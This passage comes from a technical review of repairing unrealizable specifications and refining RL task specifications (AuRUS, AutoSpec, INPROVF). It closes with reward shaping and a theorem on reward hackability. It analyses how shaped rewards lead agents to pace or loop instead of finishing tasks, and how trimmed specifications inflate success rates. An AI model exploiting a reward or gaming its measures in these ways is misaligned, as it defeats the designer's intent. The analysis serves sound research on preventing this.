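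The synthesis tool in this study already uses a strict reading of GR(1), under which a controller must follow its step-by-step rules as long as the environment has followed its own. That does not help here because the broken assumption is about a recurring event, and breaking it frees the controller from its recurring goal.

A specification is *well-separated* if the controller can never force the environment to break its assumptions. Conner and colleagues check for this with a test that goes back to Maoz and Ringert. The test keeps the assumptions but replaces the guarantees with an impossible goal, that "false" be true again and again. The controller can then win only by making an assumption fail, so if it can win from any state that the environment can reach, the specification is not well-separated.

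If a specification fails the test, the problem can be handled during synthesis or afterwards. Conner and colleagues mention methods that act during synthesis. Some look for *kind* controllers, which avoid exploiting these assumptions where possible, and others build controllers that always leave the environment a way to keep its assumptions. Their own software inspects the finished controller for deadlocks and for "traps", regions from which the goal cannot be reached, and does not install a controller that has either.

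They also tried removing the assumption and changing the guarantee so that the machine must either make coffee again and again or experience failures again and again. In six comparisons across four domains, this version without pending flags was the only one that always yielded an executable controller within the test budget. However, it guarantees coffee only if the failures eventually stop, which may be less than the designer expects. If the grinder keeps failing now and then forever, the controller can meet its guarantee without ever serving a cup, even though many of the grinds succeed.

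### Weakening what the designer wrote

Sometimes the need for a repair appears only after deployment, when the environment does something the assumptions excluded. Georgescu and colleagues treat this as an adaptation problem. The new assumptions must be weaker than the old ones and allow what happened. The new guarantees may also be weaker, and the resulting specification must be realizable. Replacing every assumption and guarantee with "true" would satisfy these conditions, so they also prefer stronger guarantees when two adaptations have the same assumptions, and stronger assumptions when two have the same guarantees.

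This last preference conflicts with the usual aim of assumption refinement, which is to assume as little as possible. They hold it because a single surprise is weak evidence of what else the environment may do. There may be several ways to loosen an assumption, and loosening it too far in one direction can leave no room for the next surprise, so the designer would then have to give up a guarantee.

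The main example is a bus arbiter whose specification assumes that nobody ever locks the bus. When somebody does lock it, an earlier repair tool drops that assumption, but also drops the rule that the arbiter grants nothing while the bus is locked. The repair could instead keep every guarantee by assuming only that the bus is unlocked again and again.

Georgescu and colleagues also suggest a different assumption, that the bus is unlocked whenever the arbiter grants access, and present it as another way to keep every guarantee. But this restates the arbiter's own rule, "grant nothing while the bus is locked", as an assumption. If somebody locks the bus permanently, an arbiter that respects the lock can never answer a request. It could meet the specification only by granting access anyway, which breaks the assumption. The 2008 condition would not exclude this repair, because an environment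 could satisfy the assumption by never locking the bus. A well-separation test would flag it, because once the bus is locked, the arbiter can violate the assumption by granting access.

Across five case studies, their learning algorithm found adaptations that kept all of the original guarantees, but this is not always possible. For example, a mine pump might have to switch on when the water is high and off when there is methane, under the assumption that the two never occur together. If they do, the controller can follow either rule but not both, and there is no logical reason to prefer one. Someone who knows that methane is explosive would keep the pump off. Georgescu and colleagues conclude that the software should return both versions of the specification and let a person who knows the domain choose.

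### Searching for a nearby formula

Brizzio, Cordy and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Repair of Unrealisable LTL Specifications Guided by Model Counting*, present AuRUS, a program that may change any assumption or guarantee and is not limited to GR(1). It uses a genetic algorithm. The initial candidates are copies of the original with a common kind of assumption added, such as "this input is true again and again". AuRUS then creates new candidates by exchanging parts between formulas and by random mutation, for example replacing "eventually" with "at the next step". It keeps the candidates with the highest scores, where the score of a candidate S′ for an original S is

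f(S′) = α · status(S′) + β · synSim(S, S′) + γ · semSim(S, S′)

The status is 1 for a realizable candidate, 0.5 for one that is satisfiable but not realizable, and lower for contradictory ones. Syntactic similarity measures how many subformulas the two versions share. Semantic similarity compares the runs that they accept, up to some fixed length:

semSim(S, S′) = ½ · [ #(S ∧ S′) / #S + #(S ∧ S′) / #S′ ]

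Here # is the number of accepted runs. Counting them is the *model counting* mentioned earlier.

A small example shows how the measure works. If p means "the robot is at a bay", there are eight possible runs of three steps, because p is either true or false at each step. "Eventually p" accepts seven, all except the run where p is never true. "Always p" accepts one, so tightening "eventually p" to "always p" keeps one of the seven runs.

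| Original | Rewrite | Runs accepted by original, rewrite and both | Semantic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| eventually p | always p | 7, 1, 1 | 0.57 |
| always p | eventually p | 1, 7, 1 | 0.57 |
| eventually p | no requirement | 7, 8, 7 | 0.94 |

The measure treats the two formulas symmetrically, so a refinement and the opposite weakening get the same score. A more serious problem is that deleting the requirement scores far better than tightening it, even though deletion lets a robot satisfy the specification without ever delivering anything. "Eventually p" excludes only one run, so removing it changes the count very little. With runs of 20 steps, the length that Brizzio and colleagues used, the similarity after deletion is within a millionth of 1.

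Deleting a goal such as "eventually p" lowers the syntactic similarity score, because "eventually p" and an empty requirement share no subformulas. But syntactic similarity had a weight of only 0.05 to 0.1 in the settings that worked best in the tests. In a long specification, deleting one short goal would also leave most subformulas in place.

Exact counting is slow, so AuRUS estimates the number of runs from paths through an automaton. The estimates can be far off, for example 108 for a formula whose exact count is 351, but the search only needs them to put formulas in the right order. When Brizzio and colleagues ranked ten sets of 50 formulas by count, the estimate reproduced the exact ranking in nine sets and misplaced two formulas in the other.

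In tests on 26 unrealizable specifications, with ten runs each, AuRUS produced at least one realizable repair in every run. The average number of repairs ranged from 3 to more than 600 per specification. On average, AuRUS produced 23 times as many repairs as random mutation, although random mutation did better on three specifications. For four specifications, AuRUS rediscovered some of the repairs that people had published. Few of its other repairs matched anything that existing tools produced. For the lift, 302 repairs had no equivalent among the outputs of three other methods, and one did.

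Brizzio and colleagues present this variety as a useful choice for engineers, but it also shows that realizability does little to narrow down what the designer meant. In their version of the bus arbiter, which starts with no assumptions, one repair assumes that the bus is available again and again. Another replaces the rule against granting access to a locked bus with a rule against granting both devices access at once. Both repaired specifications are realizable, but the second lets the arbiter ignore the lock. The experiments did not test whether engineers can reliably pick the right repair from several hundred, and Brizzio and colleagues say that a domain expert would have to review the repairs.

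### Fitting the task to the robot, or the robot to the task

A specification can also be impossible to meet because the robot lacks a component the task needs. Mallozzi, Incer and colleagues (2022), in *Contract-Based Specification Refinement and Repair for Mission Planning*, address this with *contracts*, pairs of assumptions and guarantees that software can combine algebraically. One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less, which is consistent with how refinement is used here. The robot has a library of ready-made behaviours, each with a contract, and the software searches for a combination that refines the mission.

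In the running example, a robot patrols a shop and greets customers as soon as it sees them. Suppose the library contains patrol routes but no greeting. An operation called the *quotient* computes the contract of the missing part, and the software can search other libraries for a behaviour that satisfies it, which leaves the mission as the designer wrote it. Alternatively, the operations *separation* and *merging* loosen the mission until the available behaviours satisfy it, removing as little as possible. The loosened mission reflects what the robot can already do, so the designer would need to know that the greeting had been dropped.

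*INPROVF* instead gives the robot new skills, which a language model proposes. In one example, a factory robot carries a cup between two tables under the assumption that the cup changes between full and empty only while it stands on a table. The robot must never bring an empty cup into a certain region. While the robot is carrying a full cup there, the cup becomes empty. None of the robot's existing skills covers this, so it needs a new one to turn back.

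The software first prompts the language model to describe the workspace and the current controller in plain English. It then relaxes the broken assumption to include what happened and prompts the model for new skills, each with conditions that hold before, during and after it. A parser checks the syntax, and a synthesis tool checks whether the task has become realizable. If it has not, the software turns the counterstrategy into a short message and the model tries again, up to five times. The message might say, for example, that a proposed skill would drive the robot into an obstacle.

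This approach succeeded in 35 of 36 runs, three for each of 12 violations. Without the plain-English descriptions, the success rate fell from 97% to 56%, and without the feedback it fell to 72%. A purely formal method took about as long on the smallest workspace but failed to finish within 50 minutes on the three larger ones. The experiments used o1-preview, a language model from 2024, so current models might need less help.

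The division of labour matters more for fidelity than the success rate does. The model cannot edit the guarantees, so it cannot solve the problem by allowing empty cups. A poor suggestion fails the check and only wastes time. However, the check relies on an abstract description of each skill, so it can show that driving back to the table would solve the problem, but not that the real robot can drive there.

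## Can a specification be tightened when a learner fails at it?

When a learner fails at a specification that some controller could meet, a program can try tightening the specification instead of weakening it. AutoSpec, built by Ambadkar and colleagues, does this for specifications written in SpectRL. It trains a robot, finds the part of the task where the robot keeps failing, and tightens that part using recordings of the robot's runs. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, 2026), a thesis summary, lists coarse formulas among the main limits on the practical use of logical specifications in training.

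### From formula to graph

Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, designed SpectRL for people who can list the steps of a task but would struggle to write a reward function for it. A specification takes one of four forms, where b is a condition on states, such as at_A or off_walkway:

φ ::= achieve b | φ₁ ensuring b | φ₁ ; φ₂ | φ₁ or φ₂

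A run satisfies "achieve b" if b holds at some step. It satisfies "φ₁ ensuring b" if it satisfies φ₁ and b holds at every step. It satisfies "φ₁ ; φ₂" if it splits into a first part that satisfies φ₁ and a second that satisfies φ₂. It satisfies "φ₁ or φ₂" if it satisfies at least one of them. A run counts as a success once some initial part of it satisfies the formula, so a robot that has delivered its parcel can drive home across the walkway and still succeed.

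Suppose the warehouse designer adds a stop at a scanner:

(achieve at_scanner ; (achieve at_A or achieve at_B)) ensuring off_walkway

*Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) shows how to turn any SpectRL formula into a graph. Each vertex is a region of the state space. Each edge is the smaller task of getting from one region to the next without leaving a set of safe states. "Achieve b" produces one edge, from the start to the region where b holds. "Ensuring b" adds b to the safety condition of every edge. The semicolon connects the end of one graph to the beginning of another, and "or" merges two graphs at their starting vertex.

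The scanner formula becomes a graph with three edges: start to scanner, scanner to bay A, and scanner to bay B. The robot must stay off the walkway on all three. A run satisfies the graph when it follows some path from the start to a final region and meets each edge's safety condition. Jothimurugan and colleagues proved that a run satisfies the formula exactly when it satisfies the graph, so a program can edit the graph instead of the formula.

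AutoSpec uses a slightly simpler graph than the 2021 construction, attaching a single set of safe states to each edge. Suppose the designer wants the robot to stay off the walkway until it has scanned the parcel, and to drive slowly afterwards. The 2021 construction lets the robot linger at the scanner under the walkway rule before the speed rule applies. AutoSpec cannot express that switch with a single set per edge. The difference disappears when the same rule applies throughout, as it does in the warehouse.

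### One policy for each edge

AutoSpec works on top of an existing learner. In most of the experiments this is DiRL, which Jothimurugan and colleagues introduced along with the graph. DiRL trains a separate policy for each edge, working outwards from the start. The policy for a later edge practises from the states where the earlier policies arrived. DiRL estimates how often each policy succeeds and chooses the path with the highest product of success rates. If the robot reaches the scanner on 90% of runs and gets from there to bay A on 80% of those, the product is 0.72. The robot's chance of satisfying the whole formula is at least that high, because some runs may satisfy it in a way the product doesn't count.

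The reward for an edge can be a 1 for safe arrival, or a graded reward that rises as the robot gets closer to the target region. With a graded reward, a stricter specification can be easier to learn. Suppose the part of bay A nearest the robot in a straight line lies behind a partition it cannot pass. The reward then draws the robot to the partition. If the program removes the inaccessible part from at_A, the reward draws the robot to the open side of the bay instead.

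After the first round of training, AutoSpec checks the graph's edges one at a time. If an edge's policy succeeds less often than the user's threshold, AutoSpec samples some of its runs and tries four procedures in a fixed order: SeqRefine, AddRefine, PastRefine and OrRefine. It trains a new policy after each attempt and adopts the first edit that raises the success rate above the threshold. The base learner then retrains on the altered graph. SeqRefine comes first because it only redraws boundaries, while the later procedures change the shape of the graph.

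### SeqRefine: a smaller target and a smaller safe area

SeqRefine combines two edits. ReachRefine collects every recorded state that lies in the target region b. It then draws their convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them all, like a rubber band around pins on a map. Only the part of the target inside the hull remains:

b_r = b ∩ hull(states in b that the robot reached)

AvoidRefine works from failures. It takes the runs that ended outside the safe set c, collects the last k states of each, and removes their hull from the safe set:

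c_r = c \ hull(last k states of the runs that became unsafe)

If the robot often strays onto the walkway at one blind corner, the approach to that corner becomes forbidden as well.

The new target and the new safe set each lie within the old one, so any run that meets the new conditions also meets the old ones, and the result is a refinement. The hulls can still exclude more than necessary. A hull fills the space between its points, so failures at both ends of an aisle may also close the middle, even if the middle was harmless. The proof still holds in that case, but the robot loses a usable route.

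### AddRefine: a waypoint

Some edges are too long for one policy to learn. AddRefine takes the successful runs on such an edge and marks the state halfway through each one. The hull of these midpoints, restricted to the safe set, becomes a new vertex, the waypoint. Two edges replace the old one, one from the source to the waypoint and one from the waypoint to the target, and both keep the old safety condition.

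A robot that completes both halves of the split edge has travelled from the source to the target without leaving the old safe set, so it has also completed the original edge. The new graph only rules out runs that bypass the waypoint. Because the waypoint comes from successful runs, AddRefine can help with an edge the robot completes 20% of the time but not with one it never completes.

### PastRefine: a smaller place to set out from

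PastRefine sorts the robot's positions at the start of the edge by whether the run succeeded, then fits a hyperplane between the two groups, which on a floor plan is a straight line. The successful side becomes a new vertex with the same incoming edges as the old one, and the problematic edge now starts there. The old vertex keeps its other edges.

Suppose robots that leave from the west side of the scanner area get stuck behind a conveyor, while those that leave from the east side reach bay A. After PastRefine, a robot heading for bay A has to arrive on the east side. Every run that passes through the east side also passes through the scanner area, so the edit is again a refinement.

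This argument holds only if the new region lies inside the old one. A half-plane alone would not, because it would extend across the whole hall. The published pseudocode makes the region too small, since it keeps only the recorded positions on the successful side. In a continuous space those are isolated points that a robot would almost never hit again, so a working version must also keep the area around them.

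### OrRefine: a detour through the existing graph

OrRefine works without any successful runs on the failing edge. Suppose the warehouse has two scanners, each with an edge to bay A, and something blocks the direct way from scanner 1. OrRefine adds an edge from scanner 1 to scanner 2, so the robot can reach the bay from there.

Adding an edge gives the graph a new path, but the safety conditions prevent it from accepting new runs. The added edge, from scanner 1 to scanner 2, inherits the safety condition of the failing edge from scanner 1 to bay A. The edge from scanner 2 to bay A must now meet that condition as well as its own. A robot that takes the detour therefore stays in the original edge's safe set all the way from scanner 1 to bay A, which is all that the original edge required. The specification had always permitted the detour, but the learner had no separate policies for its two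 legs. If both edges into the bay originally had the same safety condition, the new graph accepts exactly the same runs as the old one.

Ambadkar and colleagues also suggest looking for longer detours through more distant vertices. The same argument would cover these detours only if the original safety condition applied on every leg.

### How much the edits helped

Ambadkar and colleagues tested AutoSpec mainly in simulated buildings where a robot drives from room to room. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds and ran each edge's trained policy 1,000 times to estimate its success rate. They then multiplied the rates along the best path to get the success rate for the whole task. They deliberately set a high threshold of 0.99 for each edge so that the plots would show the full effect of successive refinements.

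Four of the tests took place in nine-room buildings, each with one built-in difficulty:

| Edit | Difficulty | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReachRefine | one room in the goal region is inaccessible | 15% | 85% |
| AvoidRefine | the shortest route uses a narrow, dangerous passage | 30% | 75% |
| AddRefine | the route is too long for one policy | 20% | 90% |
| PastRefine | the goal is out of reach from some states | 40% | 80% |

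In a fifth test, a wall blocked the way from one intermediate region to the goal, and the success rate on that path was 0%. SeqRefine and PastRefine could not help, but OrRefine found a route through another intermediate region. Because each building contained the kind of obstacle the edit was designed for, these tests do not show how often such obstacles cause failures elsewhere.

In the AvoidRefine result, the robot learned to take a longer route through a wider door, and every success under the stricter rule is also a success under the original one.

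The ReachRefine result is less clear. In SpectRL, a robot satisfies "achieve goal" by reaching any part of the goal region, so shrinking the region cannot make a given policy succeed more often. Under that rule, the rise from 15% to 85% has to come from better learning. But in these experiments, the software also picked a goal position at random within the target region. If a run counted as a success only when the robot reached that exact position, every run with a position in the inaccessible room was bound to fail. Trimming the region would have removed those runs, and part of the rise would reflect an easier test.

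The larger experiment used a building with 100 rooms and a longer task:

start ; (M1 or M2) ; M3 ; (M4 or M5) ; goal

AutoSpec raised DiRL's success rate from near 0 to about 60%. AutoSpec trimmed M1 with ReachRefine and M3 with PastRefine, and used OrRefine to find routes through M2.

To check that the result did not depend on one floor plan, Ambadkar and colleagues generated a new 100-room building for each of the five seeds. The start and goal were in opposite corners, the other regions were placed at random, and each pair of neighbouring rooms had a door with probability one half. DiRL alone succeeded about 20% of the time. With AutoSpec, the success rate was about 60% according to the main text, but about 50% according to the appendix. In four of the five buildings, the main difficulty was leaving a central region, which DiRL managed on only 10–15% of attempts. The appendix reports that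 AutoSpec raised this to 50–70%, while the main text describes success on critical edges rising from under 20% to over 90%. AutoSpec did much better than DiRL by either set of figures, although five buildings are a small sample.

These figures do not fit the published algorithm, which adopts an edit only if the edge then succeeds more than 99% of the time. That algorithm would have rejected an edit that brought an edge to a 50–70% success rate, so the experiments seem to have used a looser rule.

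AutoSpec also did more training than DiRL. In the 100-room experiments, it trained four to seven extra policies per seed and took about 390 seconds, compared with 240 for DiRL alone. More training on the original graph would probably not have brought DiRL's success rate up to AutoSpec's, since DiRL's rate had levelled off.

The last experiment used PandaGym, a simulator for robot arms. The arm had to reach a red region and then a green one, and it could not sense the wall between them. ReachRefine removed the part of the red region behind the wall, and PastRefine kept the part from which the arm could continue to the green region. Ambadkar and colleagues present this as evidence that hulls and hyperplanes work in high-dimensional spaces. But the state contained only the positions of the gripper and the goal, so the test doesn't show whether they work for robots whose state has hundreds of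 dimensions.

### A learner that supplied no successes

AutoSpec failed on the fixed 100-room task when Ambadkar and colleagues replaced DiRL with LSTS. *Logical Specifications-guided Dynamic Task Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shukla, Wright and colleagues, 2024) presents LSTS, which is designed to waste as little practice as possible. The agent practises an edge in short bursts, with more practice on edges where its policy is improving and none on edges it no longer needs. In the paper's running example, an agent can open a door with either of two keys. Once it has learned to reach the door with the nearer key, it stops practising the longer route from the other key. In the paper's experiments, LSTS needed far less practice than DiRL.

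In the AutoSpec experiment, the edges to M4, M5 and the goal had success rates of 0% under LSTS. Ambadkar and colleagues explain that LSTS spread its practice too thinly to master any of them. AutoSpec had no successful runs to work with and reported that it could not refine the specification. OrRefine could not help either, because M4 and M5 each have only one incoming edge and neither of the edges into the goal worked.

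Giving up was the right outcome. If no run has reached a region, the hull of the reached states is empty, so ReachRefine would replace the target with an empty region. The new specification would formally count as a refinement because it is impossible to satisfy.

Another response to such a failure is to change the training and leave the specification alone. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that divides recorded runs into subtasks, finds the one where learning has stalled and directs further training there. If that training is enough, the designer keeps every option she wrote. AutoSpec retrains an edge only after it has edited the graph, so it may tighten a specification that the learner would have satisfied with longer training.

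### What "bay A" comes to mean

ReachRefine changes the labelling function and leaves the formula as it was. The designer's specification still reads "achieve at_A", and the robot's logs still record arrivals at at_A, but at_A now covers only the part of the bay where an unsuccessful policy happened to arrive.

The loss can be large when there are few recordings. Suppose the front of bay A is four metres wide and the robot has arrived at ten random points along it. On average, n random points on a line span a fraction (n − 1)/(n + 1) of its length, so the new at_A would be about 3.3 metres wide. If the program repeats this after ten more arrivals, the width falls to about 2.7 metres. With a thousand arrivals, a single round would remove less than a centimetre, but a learner that needs help with an edge has often succeeded on it only a few times.

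Early arrivals are also unlikely to be random. If robots from the scanner always enter by the east aisle, at_A may shrink to the eastern end. The new boundary applies to every edge that leads to that vertex, so a robot coming from another scanner by the west aisle would then have to cross the bay before its delivery counts. Before adopting an edit, AutoSpec tests it only on the edge that prompted it, so this side effect appears only when the learner retrains on the rest of the graph.

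ReachRefine also keeps every part of the target that the robot reached, even if it was a bad place to end up. In the main text, Ambadkar and colleagues describe the inaccessible room in their test as a trap that the robot enters and cannot leave. But ReachRefine would keep a room that the robot had entered, because that room would contribute points to the hull. The appendix describes the room as blocked, which fits the procedure better.

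For the warehouse designer, this could be worse than a loss of options. Suppose the eastern end of bay A has a ledge, from which parcels fall a metre, and the western end has a padded ramp. She never wrote "undamaged", so her formula accepts deliveries at either end. If the early runs all use the ledge, ReachRefine excludes deliveries at the ramp. The new formula is still a refinement of hers, but it accepts only the runs that break parcels.

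A success rate would not reveal the change or show which parts of a specification a policy had to learn. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) raises the second issue about training from temporal logic. For example, if the trimmed bay is far from the walkway, a robot may have a perfect record on "off_walkway" without having learned to avoid the walkway.

### Which region did PastRefine trim?

Ambadkar and colleagues describe the PastRefine test in two ways. In the main text, the starting region includes states from which the goal is unreachable, and PastRefine concentrates learning on the "viable initial states". In the appendix, the task is to reach a region called MID and then the goal, and PastRefine trims MID. Both descriptions refer to the same figure, but they have different consequences for the designer.

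If PastRefine trimmed MID, every run still begins where it did before. A robot that enters the wrong part of MID and gets stuck fails under both versions of the task, so it has to learn to enter the right part to succeed more often. The rise from 40% to 80% is then an improvement on the original task, and the probability bound applies, so the robot completes the original task on at least 80% of runs. Trimming only rules out paths through the rest of MID, although the smaller target may make the first leg harder.

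Trimming the starting region is more troublesome because it can raise the success rate even if the robot has learned nothing. Suppose half of the starting positions have no route to the goal, and the robot succeeds from 80% of the others. Its success rate over all starting positions is 40%. If the experimenters drop the half with no route and test the robot again, the rate is 80%. These numbers are invented, but they match the published result. The match doesn't show that the result came about this way, but the result alone cannot rule it out.

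The formal definitions leave unclear how PastRefine applies to a starting vertex. PastRefine gives the new vertex the same incoming edges as the old one, but a starting vertex has none. Taken literally, the procedure would create a vertex that no run can reach and delete the edge that the robot needs. If that edge was on the only route, the new specification would be impossible to satisfy.

The program could instead shrink the starting vertex itself. But AutoSpec's definition of a graph requires the starting region to contain exactly the states where runs can begin. There are two ways to deal with this:

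- **Keep the original starting positions.** The shrunken graph no longer meets the definition, though its runs would still satisfy the original specification. The success rate then cannot exceed the share of positions that remain, which is 50% in the example.
- **Restrict where runs begin.** The graph meets the definition again, but the success rate now describes an easier environment. The theorem compares two specifications in the same environment, so it does not carry the 80% back to the original set of starting positions.

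In DiRL's graphs, the starting vertex covers the whole state space, so trimming it doesn't violate any definition. The designer would still need to know which runs count toward the success rate.

The appendix is probably the accurate account, because it gives the actual specification and plots the successful states in MID. In the warehouse, though, a program that followed the main text would no longer start robots in the corner cut off by the walkway.

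### The case for soundness without completeness

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that AutoSpec is sound, meaning that a policy for the refined task also solves the original. They do not claim that it is complete, meaning that it finds a helpful refinement whenever one exists. They argue that no method could be both, so they put soundness first. A complete method would have to decide, for any continuous environment, whether a given policy succeeds. No algorithm can do this, even for a simple task such as "reach this region with probability at least p", because some environments can encode arbitrary computer programs.

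This is a reasonable priority. When an incomplete method finds nothing, the designer still has her original specification and knows that the robot has failed. With an unsound method, she could end up with a robot that performs well at some other task.

The impossibility result explains only part of AutoSpec's incompleteness. AutoSpec estimates success rates from trial runs rather than deciding exactly whether a policy succeeds. With LSTS, it failed because it lacked data, although the combination with DiRL had found useful refinements for the same task. Ambadkar and colleagues acknowledge that AutoSpec can miss a refinement when success is very rare, and that the regions it draws may not be the best possible. Neither their theorem nor the acceptance test favours the edit that removes the least. A refinement that keeps one square metre of the bay is as acceptable as one that keeps nearly all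 of it, if the robot reaches the remaining area often enough.

AutoSpec also requires a run's success to be detectable after finitely many steps, so it can work on "reach a bay" but not on "reach a bay again and again", the usual kind of goal in GR(1). Ambadkar and colleagues suggest splitting such a task into a finite first part, which the current procedures could refine, and a repeating part, which would need new procedures.

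## When does changing a reward leave the best policy unchanged?

AutoSpec's soundness proof covers its edits to the graph, but not the numerical reward the learner trains on. DiRL's graded reward, for example, depends on the distance to the target, a quantity that isn't in the designer's formula. Researchers call such added guidance *reward shaping*. It can make a task learnable, but it can also change which policy is best, even if it rewards only steps in the right direction.

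### A bonus that pays for pacing

Suppose the robot stands two steps from a bay, a delivery is worth 3 and ends the run, and γ is 0.9. To speed up learning, the designer adds 1 for each step towards the bay and nothing for a step back. The robot can deliver the parcel, or it can pace back and forth forever:

finish: 1 + 0.9 × (1 + 3) = 4.6

pace: 1 + 0 + 0.9² + 0 + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3

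Without the bonus, finishing earns 2.7 and pacing earns nothing. With it, the best policy never delivers.

If the delivery were worth 4, finishing would earn 5.5 and would again be the best policy. But how much the delivery must be worth to keep the bonus from changing the best policy depends on γ. At γ = 0.99, pacing earns about 50, and the delivery would have to be worth about 49 for finishing to match it.

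In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) gave a similar bonus to simulated agents on a 9-by-9 grid. The agents had to find the only opening in a wall or in a strip of deadly lava, and earned extra reward for every move that brought them closer to the goal. None of the 20 agents learned its task in 3 million training steps, and in the final tests they moved in loops in almost every episode.

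### Potential-based shaping

The designer can keep the guidance if she also charges the robot for steps back. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out in 1999 how much to charge. Their method starts with a *potential* Φ, a function that gives each state a number, such as how close the robot is to the bay. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

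Over a whole run, the discounted extra rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The second contributes γ²Φ(s₂), which the third takes away, and so on. Mathematicians say that such a sum *telescopes*. After N steps, all that remains is

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the run goes on forever and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero, so the robot's total is its original total minus Φ(s₀). A policy cannot change where the run starts, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. This holds in every environment.

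In the pacing example, let Φ be 0 where the robot starts and 1 next to the bay. Φ must be 0 at the bay, because the run ends there. A step forward from the start now earns 0.9 and a step back loses 1. A round trip therefore earns 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, and finishing earns 0.9 + 0.9 × (3 − 1) = 2.7. Both totals are the same as before the designer added anything.

The shaping preserves the gaps in return between policies as well as the best policy, so a policy within 0.1 of the best on the shaped reward is also within 0.1 of the best on the original. The rewrite is therefore robust as Alur and colleagues define it.

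The guarantee holds even if the potential is badly wrong, which makes it attractive for automated rewriting. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), a model that judges images supplies only the potential, so its mistakes cannot change the best policies.

A program may revise the potential during training, provided that the value the robot gains on entering a state equals the value it loses on leaving. The terms then still cancel. Bahrpeyma (2026) reviews this condition in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Software can easily break it, because many learners store past steps and train on them again later, and some of the stored bonuses may come from an older version of the potential.

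### Where a run ends

Most training runs end, and the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) then matters because the agent's actions affect the state in which they end. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. Entering the first gives a reward of 0 and entering the second gives 100, but the first has a potential of 1,000 and the second only 10. With shaping, an agent moving from a state with potential 0 earns 1,000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second. It therefore wrongly prefers the first whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

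Grześ proposes setting the potential to zero in whichever state a run stops, including runs that stop at a time limit. He had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the last step, but this doesn't solve the problem because the leftover then depends on the potential of the second-to-last state.

Two edits that look interchangeable can also lead to different best policies when runs can end. Suppose the designer wants to keep the robot off the walkway. She could subtract 0.02 for each step on it or add 0.02 for each step off it. The second reward equals the first plus 0.02 at every step. If runs never end, that constant leaves the best policy unchanged and has the potential form, with Φ equal to −2 everywhere when γ is 0.99.

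But if a delivery ends the run, Φ must be 0 at the bay, and a constant reward no longer has the right form. Suppose the bay is 20 steps away and a delivery is worth 1. Delivering then earns about 1.2, while parking beside the walkway forever earns 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2. The robot therefore earns more under the bonus by staying away from the bay, whereas the penalty would have kept it working.

### Is the potential form the only safe one?

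Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Khabibullaev and Dandekar summarise it this way: a designer who knows nothing about an environment's dynamics or its rewards can be sure of keeping the best policies only if her shaping has the potential form.

A bonus of the potential form leaves the best policy unchanged because any two routes from the same start to the end of a run collect the same total bonus, −Φ(s₀). If a bonus does not have this form, there is an environment where two such routes collect different totals. Suppose the eastern route collects 1 more in bonus than the western one, but the western route is better by 0.5 under the original reward. The robot then goes east. A designer who doesn't know the environment can't rule this out.

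In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a language model writes rewards without this restriction. The paper points out that even a one-time milestone bonus can change which runs score best. The robot may make a detour to collect the bonus.

In a particular environment, many other changes are safe. The pacing bonus is safe if a delivery is worth 4. The designer could also add a penalty for an action that no best policy takes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises the full set of changes that preserve the best policies of a given task. But she would more or less have to solve the task to know which actions the best policies avoid, and she is editing the reward because the learner has not solved it.

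### The same best policy, but different learning

Preserving the best policies doesn't mean that a learner will find one. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can make learning arbitrarily slow. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) helps explain why. For several common algorithms, adding the shaping reward has the same effect on learning as using Φ as the learner's first estimate of how good each state is. With a poor potential, the learner therefore starts with poor estimates and has to correct them.

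Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared two potentials on their grids, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal and the other on the shortest path around obstacles. In the lava task, where agents saw a 7-by-7 area, the success rate averaged over all of training was 84% with the shortest-path potential, 56% without shaping and 45% with the straight-line potential. The difference between the last two was within the noise. The straight line often points at the lava, while the shortest path leads through the opening.

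Even the better potential, based on shortest paths, sometimes did harm. In the wall task with the view reduced to 5 by 5, three of the ten agents with this potential never learned, although all ten agents without shaping did. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested one possible cause, a small reward that the potential adds for every step spent away from the goal. When they reversed the sign of that reward, two of ten agents still failed to learn, so the cause remains unknown.

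The rule about endings also made agents die more often early in training. Both potentials were negative everywhere except where a run ended, whether at the goal or in the lava, so stepping into the lava brought an immediate bonus. Halfway along the route, this bonus was 0.5 under the straight-line potential, while the best step towards the goal gave about 0.12. Over a complete run, the bonuses add up to the same amount whether the agent dies or arrives, so dying is never the best policy. But during the first 500,000 steps with the wider view, 53% of practice runs ended in the lava under the straight-line potential, compared with 23% without shaping. Failures during practice matter to the designer if a robot is learning in a real warehouse.

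### Why small edits are rarely safe

A theorem by Skalse and colleagues shows that most edits to a reward are not harmless, however small, at least under their strict definition. By that definition, two rewards are hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders.

The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, and to rewards that depend only on the present step. The set of policies must include at least one policy along with every policy whose action probabilities differ only slightly from that policy's. If two rewards are unhackable on such a set, and neither gives every policy in the set the same value, then both rank those policies in the same order.

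The proof rests on the fact that a policy's value is linear in how often it does each thing. Let d^π(s, a) be the discounted number of times that policy π takes action a in state s. Then

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · d^π(s, a)

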